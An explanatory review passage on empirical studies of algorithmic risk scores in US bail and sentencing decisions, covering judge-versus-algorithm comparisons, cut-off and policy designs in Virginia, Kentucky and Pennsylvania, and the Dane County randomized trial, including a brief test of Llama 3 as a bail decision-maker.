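The rate rises by half a point for every 5 points of extra leniency, so extrapolating gives 13% for all 800 defendants. The algorithm's decisions would have led to 104 cases of misconduct, compared with 120 under Stone, so her discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points. An analyst who looked only at the low-scoring defendants whom the judges released would have put the algorithm's rate at 12%, which is too low.

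Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges, at nine different score cut-offs. They estimated that the misconduct rate under the algorithm would be 11.5% if it released the safest 69% of defendants and 14.7% if it released everybody.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. On average, the misconduct rate among a judge's released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rate. That difference is about 15% of the average misconduct rate.

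Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. Random release is a very low standard, since a judge who followed the algorithm except for some random overrides would usually do better by keeping part of the algorithm's accuracy.

These results look worse for the judges because they could see the score. If reducing misconduct was their only aim, they could have copied the algorithm's ranking whenever they had nothing useful to add. To copy it exactly, though, they would have had to do some arithmetic, because the comparison uses a finer version of the new-arrest score, from 0 to 30, that has to be calculated from the factors listed in the report.

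The 90% is an estimate from a statistical model that adjusts for chance. Before that adjustment, 76% of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm. The 90% estimate has a standard error of 6.1 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval includes 100%. The evidence that any judge really beats the algorithm is therefore fairly weak.

The evidence that judges differ is stronger. Among the 54 judges with enough cases to split into earlier and later halves, a judge whose earlier cases predicted a cost 1 point higher had a cost 0.69 points higher in the later cases (standard error 0.27). This suggests lasting differences in skill, but it doesn't show whether the best judges outperform the algorithm or only come closer to it than other judges do.

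### Where the straight line could go wrong

In the invented example, Ruiz detained 40 low-scoring defendants, and the line implies that 9 of them would have committed misconduct. But suppose Ruiz is good at identifying who would commit misconduct, and the true number is 24. The rate for all 800 would then be 14.9%, almost the same as Stone's 15%. If lenient judges detain only the few most dangerous people, the misconduct rate rises steeply as the release rate approaches 100%, and a straight line doesn't capture that rise.

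The real figures give some reason to worry about this. If 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, and only 14.7% of all defendants would have if released, then the rate among those detained would have been only about 9%. Judges would have been jailing people who were much safer than those they released. Yet the detained defendants had about 16 prior arrests on average, compared with 8 for those released. Judges may have chosen that badly, but the 14.7% estimate may also be too low. Its standard error is 1 percentage point, and if the true rate were 16%, the average judge would do about as well as random release.

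The comparison with the algorithm is less certain. Judges released 88% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and about 14% of those released committed misconduct. For the algorithm's recommendations to do as badly as the judges, the 12% whom judges detained would have needed a misconduct rate of about 27% if released. That rate is high but not implausible, since judges had singled these people out, and 29% of the defendants released against advice to detain committed misconduct.

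Angelova and colleagues ran many checks, including these:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curve in place of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed hearings only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
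| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| Felony cases only | 78% | 14% |

The left-hand column is fairly stable, but the right-hand one varies widely. The abstract's claim that "most judges do no better than random" therefore deserves much less confidence than the comparison with the algorithm.

In the most reassuring check, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then assumed the best and worst about the remaining defendants. Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The range is narrow because at least one judge generally released everyone at the lower cut-offs. But the highest of 62 estimated release rates will partly reflect chance, especially since some judges had little more than 100 cases.

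Without the near-random assignment of judges, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

### Judges who want something else

The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so judges who obey it and do worse than the algorithm are doing their job worse. The table suggests that judges would still do worse even if they cared much more about violence than about missed hearings. A concern for racial equality doesn't explain the result. About two-thirds of judges had a larger gap than the algorithm between their release rates for white and non-white defendants of equal risk, and the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps.

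Angelova and colleagues also repeated the analysis separately by defendants' race, age, education and type of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. This makes it less likely that judges were knowingly taking extra risks for one of these groups, but it can't detect aims that cut across them. For example, a judge might release a mother because nobody else can look after her children. The judge knows this is a risk, but the study counts the result as a bad prediction. The same comparison would be much harder to interpret at sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue other aims such as leniency towards the young.

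*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) addresses this problem more generally. Researchers usually don't know what a decision-maker wants or everything she knows. The paper sets out conditions under which data on decisions and outcomes can still reveal systematic prediction mistakes, and derives a statistical test for them. Applied to pretrial release in New York City, the test suggested that at least 20% of judges made such mistakes about who would fail to appear in court.

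That figure doesn't contradict the 90%. It is a minimum from a different city, and it is for judges whose predictions are systematically wrong given the available information. Angelova and colleagues count every judge who does worse than one particular algorithm, and they have to assume more about what judges want.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues called 19 of the judges "high-skill". The label is generous, because it covers every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. The misconduct rate for these 19 was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while for the other 43 it was 3.5 points higher. Some of this difference is probably luck, because the researchers used the same results to sort the judges.

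Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, then estimated what would have happened if the judges had always acted as predicted.

| Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm's | 19 high-skill judges | Other 43 judges |
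|---|---|---|
| If they had always acted as the model predicted | +0.2 points | +0.7 points |
| What they actually did | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |

Departing from their own usual pattern seems to have helped the 19 and hurt the others. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the paper, private information lets a skilled judge and an algorithm do better together than the algorithm does alone. That may be right, but the researchers haven't identified most of this information. When they added details from the reports judges receive, such as homelessness and the pretrial officer's warnings, to the model, the predicted results barely changed. Judges based their decisions mostly on those same reports, so it isn't clear what the 19 saw in them.

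The two groups differed in a few ways. An out-of-state address lowered a defendant's chance of release by 9 points with the 43 judges but only 3 with the 19, and it didn't predict misconduct particularly well. The 43 were also more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. Former police officers were less likely to be among the 19, while years of experience made no clear difference. In a survey that 28 judges completed, the high-skill judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances.

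The 19 also attached different conditions to release. They ordered pretrial supervision 13 percentage points more often than the others for defendants with the same score, and drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often, while setting cash bail 10 points less often. These conditions could also explain their results, because supervision and treatment may have made defendants behave better. A judge could then have a low misconduct rate without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. The study's method does not account for this, because it assumes that each defendant would behave the same whichever judge released him.

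Angelova and colleagues also looked at how judges reacted after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, so the case gave the judge at the hearing little information about the next defendants. Even so, release rates fell by 5.4 points over the following four shifts (standard error 1.7) and were back to normal by the fourth. They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones.

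The drop was 5.6 points among the 43 judges, while the 19 showed no change. The difference between the groups narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Most of the extra detentions went against advice to release. Such overrides do not come from private information about the defendant, but they would look the same as any others in a log of overrides.

### Discretion over a tool already in use

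Every judge in the study saw the scores, so the study can't estimate the effect of showing them. The recommendation clearly had some influence, because release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detain. But a judge whose misconduct rate is 3 points above the algorithm's might have been 6 points above it without the advice, or level with it. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is therefore no reason to stop showing them the score. That finding may also not apply to other tools, because in the Dane County trial the score alone did worse than human decisions.

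The study does not estimate the exact effect of a citywide ban on overrides either, since a ban would also move every judge to the algorithm's release rate. The average release rate would change little, because the algorithm recommends release for about 85% of defendants and judges release 83%. The change could be large for individual judges, whose release rates run from just above 70% to over 95%.

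Judges can also become more or less likely to follow a tool's advice when neither the tool nor their skill has changed. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout.

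A likely reason is that a judge who releases someone against the recommendation can expect blame if that person commits a crime, while few voters will hear about someone the judge jailed unnecessarily.

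## Score cut-offs and policy changes in sentencing and bail

Courts usually introduce a risk-score tool on a fixed date and change its recommendation at a fixed score. Researchers can use either the date or the cut-off as a rough substitute for hiding scores at random, which courts seldom do.

The first design, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a score cut-off. If a tool recommends release for scores below 14, defendants who score 13 and 14 are nearly alike, but the tool recommends release only for those who score 13. The judge sees the tool's output in both cases, so the display (Z) is the same and only the recommendation (A) differs. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the recommendation for cases near the cut-off.

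The second design, known as difference-in-differences, compares cases that are eligible for the tool with ineligible ones, before and after it arrives:

display effect = change among eligible cases − change among ineligible cases

Suppose incarceration falls from 70% to 66% among eligible offenders and from 80% to 79% among the rest. The estimated display effect is the difference between these changes, a fall of 3 percentage points. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed equally without the tool, but it covers all eligible cases and compares having the tool with not having it. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) uses a variant in a Texas county, comparing defendants booked just before a risk-score policy began with those booked just after.

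### Virginia's diversion recommendation

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In July 2002, its courts began using a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines would normally recommend jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the score's worksheet. If the score is low enough, the cover sheet sent to the judge has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge can still impose the normal guidelines sentence without giving a reason.

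Stevenson and Doleac (2024) used both designs to study this tool in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Their 2019 draft gives the detailed results, and the 2023 *Online Appendix* to the published article updates several of them.

The recommendation affected sentencing at the cut-off. Offenders who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The 23% comes from a formula that gives more weight to differences among short sentences. Measured in months, the gap in the appendix is 1.75 (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 3.3), or about 16% of the average sentence of 10.7 months.

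A prosecutor who wanted a particular sentence might have altered a score slightly to move an offender across the cut-off, which would make the offenders on either side differ. Stevenson and Doleac found no sudden change at the cut-off in offenders' age, race, sex, prior convictions or guidelines sentence, so prosecutors probably didn't do this often.

Even so, judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44% of cases. They also diverted 16% of the offenders who had no such recommendation. (*Risk Assessment as Policy*, David Hausman's study of immigration detention, cites slightly different figures from Stevenson and Doleac, in which judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it.) Many of these decisions were really the prosecutor's, because most cases ended in guilty pleas and the two sides often agreed on the sentence beforehand.

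The before-and-after comparison found almost no overall change. In the appendix, the tool raised the chance of incarceration by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 2.7. The share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9). When the researchers counted the three years from release instead, the rise was a statistically significant 1.6 points. The draft had found weak signs of fewer new charges after five or seven years, but the appendix doesn't include them. Virginia therefore met neither aim, since the tool didn't reduce incarceration and there is no good evidence that it reduced crime.

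### How a cut-off can matter when the tool does not

These results are compatible because the cut-off comparison doesn't include anyone sentenced without the tool. In the invented example below, half of the eligible offenders in each county get a recommendation for diversion, and nothing else about the score affects sentencing.

| Share incarcerated | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, everyone | 70% | 70% |
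| With the tool, recommended for diversion | 64% | 67% |
| With the tool, not recommended | 70% | 73% |
| Gap at the cut-off | 6 points | 6 points |
| Overall effect of the tool | −3 points | 0 |

Judges in County A become more lenient towards people with the recommendation and treat everyone else as before. In County B, judges also become harsher towards people without it, but the gap at the cut-off is the same in both counties.

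Virginia resembles County B. The tool was meant only to divert people, but judges seem to have treated an empty box as a warning. Older records had no risk scores, so Stevenson and Doleac predicted the scores from offenders' age, sex, offence and criminal history. After Virginia adopted the tool, sentences rose by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of offenders and fell by about 7% for the safest fifth.

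Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend harsher treatment, by raising the top of the guidelines range by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores. After it was introduced, sentences for rape fell by about 24% and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. But offenders just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it, so an analyst who compared only these two groups would conclude that the tool made sentencing harsher.

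Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, and several judges told them so. This is plausible, but sex offenders were only 3% of the cases, and the result doesn't hold for all of them. In *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences for sexual assault became longer.

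### Leniency towards young offenders

If judges shifted jail time from safer to riskier offenders, reoffending should have fallen. It did not, and Stevenson and Doleac think one reason is that judges were unwilling to act on age, one of the score's most important inputs. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the nonviolent score, while having been to jail or prison at least five times as an adult adds 9. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert offenders under 23 than older ones with the same score and guidelines sentence.

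To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated full compliance. Everyone below the cut-off received a sentence without jail, and everyone above it received a sentence predicted only from their score and guidelines range. In the simulation, incarceration of under-23s rose by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, compared with 4 points in practice. Under four other definitions of compliance, reported in the appendix, the relative rise was 8 to 16 points.

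A relative rise doesn't necessarily mean more young people in jail. In one of the four versions, the researchers removed jail from every low-risk offender's sentence and left all other sentences as they were, so nobody got a longer sentence than they really received. The relative rise for young offenders was 12 points, even though the tool lowered incarceration by 19 points overall. Apart from the 4-point rise that had already happened, young offenders did worse only because fewer of them qualified for diversion.

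The score's poor predictions may be a bigger reason than leniency towards the young that reoffending didn't fall. Given one offender who was reconvicted and one who wasn't, the reconvicted offender has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's more complex model, which used more information, reached only 59%. With predictions this poor, moving jail time towards people with high scores can't prevent many crimes, even if judges follow the advice.

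The researchers also checked whether jail caused crime, which could have cancelled the benefit of locking up riskier people. The cut-off comparison suggests that jail reduced crime. Offenders just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. That estimate is surprisingly large, given that they were only 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated. New convictions did not differ significantly.

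### When an override is a mistake

Unlike the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, sentencing judges may consider more than risk, including how much an offender is to blame. Courts have long sentenced young people more leniently because they are more impulsive and many of them grow out of crime. A judge who gives a high-scoring 20-year-old probation may know exactly how likely he is to reoffend and still think prison would be wrong.

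Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason, including in bail, since bail judges may also dislike jailing teenagers. But that can't fully explain the bail results, because Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm within every age group.

Giving a judge the information she might be missing can help distinguish a mistake from a different aim. An accurate score should change her decisions if she spares young offenders because she underestimates their risk, but not if she already knows the risk and cares about something else. In Virginia, the score moved judges only 4 points towards harsher treatment of the young, whereas full compliance would have moved them about 15. This suggests that most of the leniency was deliberate, although judges who distrusted the score would have behaved the same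 way.

Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges overrode the official score when a second risk score, built from other court data, disagreed with it, and found no sign that they did. Judges might still have known things about risk that weren't in the data, but the test doesn't support the idea that overrides corrected the tool's errors.

An override that serves another aim isn't necessarily a good one. Among offenders with the same score, sentence under the guidelines and judge, sentences were about 23% shorter for under-23s than for older offenders, about 12% shorter for women than for men, and about 12% longer for Black offenders than for others. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study that found a similar pattern. Judges more often refused alternatives to jail for Black offenders whom the tool had recommended for probation, and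 their jail terms averaged about a month longer than those of similar white offenders.

The statistical evidence on age and race is of the same kind. It shows which offenders benefit from overrides, but not whether the reason is acceptable, which is a legal and moral question. Leniency towards the young has a long history in law, while no court would defend race as a reason for a longer sentence.

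### Adding a recommendation to an existing score

A prediction estimates how likely something is, and a recommendation advises what to do about it. Courts usually introduce both at once, so researchers can't tell which one changed judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found an exception in Kentucky, where bail judges already had a risk score when the legislature added a recommendation.

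A court employee used a checklist to calculate the score, which ran from 0 to 24. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a pending case added 7 points and a prior felony conviction added 1. The employee then phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The employee could tell the judge whether the defendant was at low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24) risk, but not the exact score.

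From 8 June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which can keep people in jail because they are poor. McKay describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay $7,500. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the method of calculating scores didn't change.

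The legislature's choice of cut-off had little to do with prediction. About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have applied to scores below 4 instead of the legislature's cut-off of 14.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, before and after the law. The law also required police to stop making arrests for many minor offences, so she left those offences out. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, or about 50%, from a base of 31%.

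She then looked at the score cut-offs. The table shows how much more often judges released defendants without money bail when a defendant's score was just below each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk (13 to 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk (5 to 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

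The gap between scores of 13 and 14 existed before the law. The judge heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and people who scored 14 were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. The remaining 6.2 points are an increase of about 40% over the 16% release rate at a score of 14.

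But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing "moderate" or "high" for the first time.

Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate how often judges had already used risk levels before the law. Defendants just above and just below that cut-off received the same recommendation, so the gap between them reflects only the risk level. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases.

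The rest of the calculation gives a range for the effect of the recommendation:

- If the whole 6.5-point gap before the law came from the 80% of cases in which judges used risk levels, the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" was 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. This is the largest it could be.
- The law introduced risk levels in the other 20% of cases, which could account for up to 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points.
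- The recommendation itself therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% for cases near the cut-off.

This range isn't a confidence interval. It treats the 80% as exact, although that figure relies on less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used risk levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the bottom of the range at about zero.

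Albright strengthened the result with a simpler check on people arrested for misdemeanours who scored 0, meaning they had none of the risk factors on the checklist. Any judge could see that these people were low risk, so the official risk level would have given judges almost no new information. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, from 66%.

### Blame for a visible mistake

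One of the two explanations Albright considers for why a recommendation might change decisions is that judges learn something about the defendant's risk from it. The Kentucky results count against this explanation, because it predicts no effect on judges who already knew the risk level.

She prefers liability as the explanation. Judges can expect more blame for a release that goes wrong than for jailing someone unnecessarily, and a recommendation to release lets them share that blame with the legislature.

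The evidence fits this account, but it also fits others that Albright doesn't test. Judges may have felt a duty to do what the legislature wanted, or they may have set money bail less often because they now had to give a reason for it. The recommendation may also have shown them how much risk the state was willing to accept, which is new information even for a judge who knows the defendant's risk level. One test of the liability account would be whether the recommendation had more influence just before elections, as advice to detain did in the study of bail judges facing re-election.

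The Kentucky results show that a recommendation can change decisions without any improvement in the prediction behind it. They don't show whether those decisions were better, because Albright measured bail decisions, not later arrests or missed hearings. Also, some of the defendants released without money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

A recommendation's influence also depends on how independent the decision-maker is. Hausman found that US immigration officers almost never overrode their tool's advice to detain someone, and suggested that they may lack the independence to override it. According to Albright, Hausman's study also found that releases fell by half after the agency removed the tool's recommendations to release, but the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time.

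### Pennsylvania judges who ignored their tool

In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a risk score intended to help judges identify candidates for alternatives to prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's Sentencing Commission, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the score. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The Commission found in an early analysis that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

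Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. She thinks they probably knew more about risk scores than most judges, so the others may have used the tool even less.

Pruss blames this on the way the state designed and introduced the tool. Dislike of algorithms doesn't seem to be the cause, because even judges who strongly supported risk scores in general criticized this one. After more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions, the Commission removed the most controversial parts. An earlier version showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version shows only "Additional Information" for low- and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" is advice to seek more information, usually by ordering a background report from the probation department. Judges also received poor information about the tool, and counties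 already had their own customs about when to order reports.

An adherence rate could hide all of this. In a county where judges order a report for every defendant, their decisions would match every recommendation to order one, even if they never looked at the tool. These would all be "already agreeing" cases, in the terms used earlier.

Before the launch, the Commission had paid for an outside review of the tool's accuracy and fairness. The review predicted that the tool would make counties more consistent in ordering reports, but it assumed that judges would always follow the recommendations. Because judges ignored the tool, its display effect on their decisions was probably close to zero, and a more accurate score wouldn't have changed that. Pruss mentions that the tool may still have created extra work for probation staff and longer waits in jail before trial.

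## Trials that show or hide a score in courts and child protection

Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose the bail hearings at which the court would see a risk score from the Public Safety Assessment, which Virginia, Kentucky and Pennsylvania did not do with their scores. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It could directly measure the effect of showing the score, without relying on a cut-off or a start date.

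### The Dane County trial

The assessment uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex. It scores the risk of a missed hearing and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people at higher risk of a violent crime. The developers based the scores on past data about defendants, according to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which ran the trial. A separate formula combines the scores with local policies and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and a level of supervision.

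An official called a commissioner makes the decision, although the academic papers on the trial refer to a judge. In a randomly selected half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers for both sides received the scores and the recommendation. The decision doesn't fully determine who goes to jail, because some defendants pay their cash bail and go home, while some with signature bonds stay in jail for reasons such as a request from immigration authorities to hold them.

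The final results appeared in January 2024. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. The change is easy to see among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, the second highest:

| Decision | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
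| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

Outcomes were similar with and without the score. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities showed no statistically significant differences either.

Danser and colleagues conclude that the assessment "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. The academic papers use interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, so the full trial had roughly 4,700. With that many cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 1-point difference in new crime would run from about −1.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes a large reduction in crime but not a small one.

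Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing hearings missed them only slightly more often than others. The other is that bail rarely changed what defendants did. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail.

If the 5% figure is right, the trial had almost no chance of finding an effect on crime. In the interim data, showing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If the score changed 5.6% of decisions and bail could deter 5% of those defendants, it would affect behaviour in about 3 cases per 1,000. Even those effects would partly cancel out, because the score led to cash bail for some defendants and signature bonds for others. The interim counts show cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6%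 with it.

Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

### Sorting defendants by how they would behave

A score could improve bail decisions without reducing crime, for example by sparing harmless people from cash bail. To look for such improvements, an analyst has to compare each decision with how the defendant would have behaved.

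*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and others, was the first academic analysis of the trial. It estimated how showing the score changed decisions within each of the safe, risky and preventable groups described earlier. A helpful score should lead to more cash bail for preventable cases and less for safe ones. Imai and his co-authors found little overall effect in the interim data.

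Suppose that 27% of defendants would commit a new crime if everybody received a signature bond, and 22% would if everybody received cash bail. Then 22% are risky, 5% are preventable and the remaining 73% are safe. These percentages are right only if cash bail never causes crime. It would cause crime if a man who can't pay loses his job while in jail and later steals because he has no income.

The 27% and 22% are also unknown in practice. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the score, but the judge still chose who received cash bail. Imai and his co-authors therefore had to assume that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, those who received cash bail and those who didn't would have behaved alike on average under the same decision. That is a strong assumption for a bail hearing, because it rules out private information such as the sister's promise of a lift to court.

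### Comparing error rates that nobody knows

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid both assumptions by looking only at how a defendant would behave with a signature bond. They count two kinds of decision as wrong: a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime (a wrong release), and cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime with a signature bond (needless cash bail).

The court's records show the wrong releases. They don't show how much cash bail was needless, because nobody sees what those defendants would have done with a signature bond. But every harmless defendant received one decision or the other, so

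needless cash bail = all harmless defendants − harmless defendants given signature bonds

The records contain the last number but not the total. Because the trial chose at random when to show the score, the total is the same in both groups on average. When the analyst subtracts one group from the other, it cancels:

change in needless cash bail = harmless people given signature bonds without the score − harmless people given them with it

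In this invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants. The records contain the first two rows, while the other rows depend on how many defendants are harmless.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 180 | 165 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 570 | 575 |
| Needless cash bail if 650 are harmless | 80 | 75 |
| All errors if 650 are harmless | 260 | 240 |
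| Needless cash bail if 750 are harmless | 180 | 175 |
| All errors if 750 are harmless | 360 | 340 |

The judge's error rate without the score could be 26% or 36%, and we can't tell which from the records. In either case, showing the score prevents 20 errors per 1,000 cases, 15 of them wrong releases and 5 needless cash bail orders.

The two kinds of error needn't count equally. If w is the harm of needless cash bail relative to a wrong release, then

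change in total harm = change in wrong releases + w × change in needless cash bail

With w = 2, the example gives −15 − 10, or a reduction equivalent to 25 wrong releases.

This method allows the judge to use any private information, but it assumes that showing the score affects defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing at which the commissioner told the defendant that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The remark would violate this assumption only if hearing about the score changed how the defendant behaved.

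Supervision is a more serious concern because the analysis omits it, even though the recommendation covers it. If the score led to closer supervision that prevented some crimes, the totals would no longer cancel, and the calculation would wrongly count the judge's better supervision as better choices. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce the effect of one case on another.

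They found no statistically significant change in wrong releases, needless cash bail or total errors, overall or by race or sex. They also found no clear sign that the score helped the judge choose when to override advice, whether the advice was for or against cash bail.

One of the paper's headings states that the recommendations do not improve human decisions, but the interim data are too imprecise to support that. Given the number of cases and the rates of signature bonds and new crime, the margin of error for the change in total errors should be about 7 percentage points either way. If the score changed the judge's decision in 5.6% of cases and corrected a mistake every time, errors would fall by only 5.6 points, which is within that margin, so the trial could have missed it.

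### Judging an algorithm that never decided a case

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues can still calculate the best and worst results it could have had, because its results would differ from the judge's only in cases where the two disagree.

Without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Records of how they behaved show whether cash bail would have been a mistake. She set cash bail for 89 defendants for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with one. The analyst first assumes that none of the 89 would have committed crimes, which is the best case for the tool, and then that all of them would have.

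To see how this works, suppose that a quarter of the 195, or 49 people, committed a new crime. A quarter is the rate across all the cases, but the figure for these 195 is an assumption. If the tool had decided all 943 cases in the group, errors would have changed as follows:

| | Judge released, tool advised cash bail (195) | Judge set cash bail, tool advised release (89) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
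| Wrong releases | −49 | 0 to +89 | −49 to +40 |
| Needless cash bail | +146 | −89 to 0 | +57 to +146 |
| All errors | +97 | −89 to +89 | +8 to +186 |

The tool would have set needless cash bail for at least 57 more people than the judge did, regardless of how the 89 would have behaved. But it might have made more or fewer wrong releases than she did.

The other half of the trial, in which the judge saw the score, narrows these ranges. She set cash bail against the recommendation in 7.4% of those cases, compared with 9.4% when the score was hidden. More of the people recommended for signature bonds therefore received them, and the records show how they behaved. Because cases were assigned at random, the researchers can apply this information to the group whose scores were hidden.

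The published results follow the same pattern as the example. The tool alone would produce substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in wrong releases. For new crime, the tool's total errors are clearly higher than the judge's only among non-white defendants. The abstract's claim of "worse classification performance" is therefore mostly about needless cash bail.

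For new crime, the data favour the judge over the tool if w, which measures how bad needless cash bail is relative to a wrong release, is at least 1.78. Below that, they don't clearly favour either. An earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent crime. New violent crimes occurred in 5% of cases, so nearly all the extra people for whom the tool recommended cash bail were harmless by that measure. The data didn't favour the tool at any w from 0.01 to 100.

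The same method works for any rule that an analyst can apply to the old cases. The researchers gave the assessment's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to act as a Dane County judge and choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 too would have set much more needless cash bail, with no clear difference in wrong releases. This isn't strong evidence about language models in general. The researchers told Llama 3 to set cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that, and a different prompt might have made it more lenient. Llama 3 also received only information that had predicted poorly in this county.

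Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for cases where showing the score would help. Their best rule showed it only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores for the other two risks. This rule would reduce errors by about 1 percentage point, so the county would gain little from choosing when to show the score.

### Why an algorithm beat most judges in another city

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, but in Dane County the algorithm did worse than the judge. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

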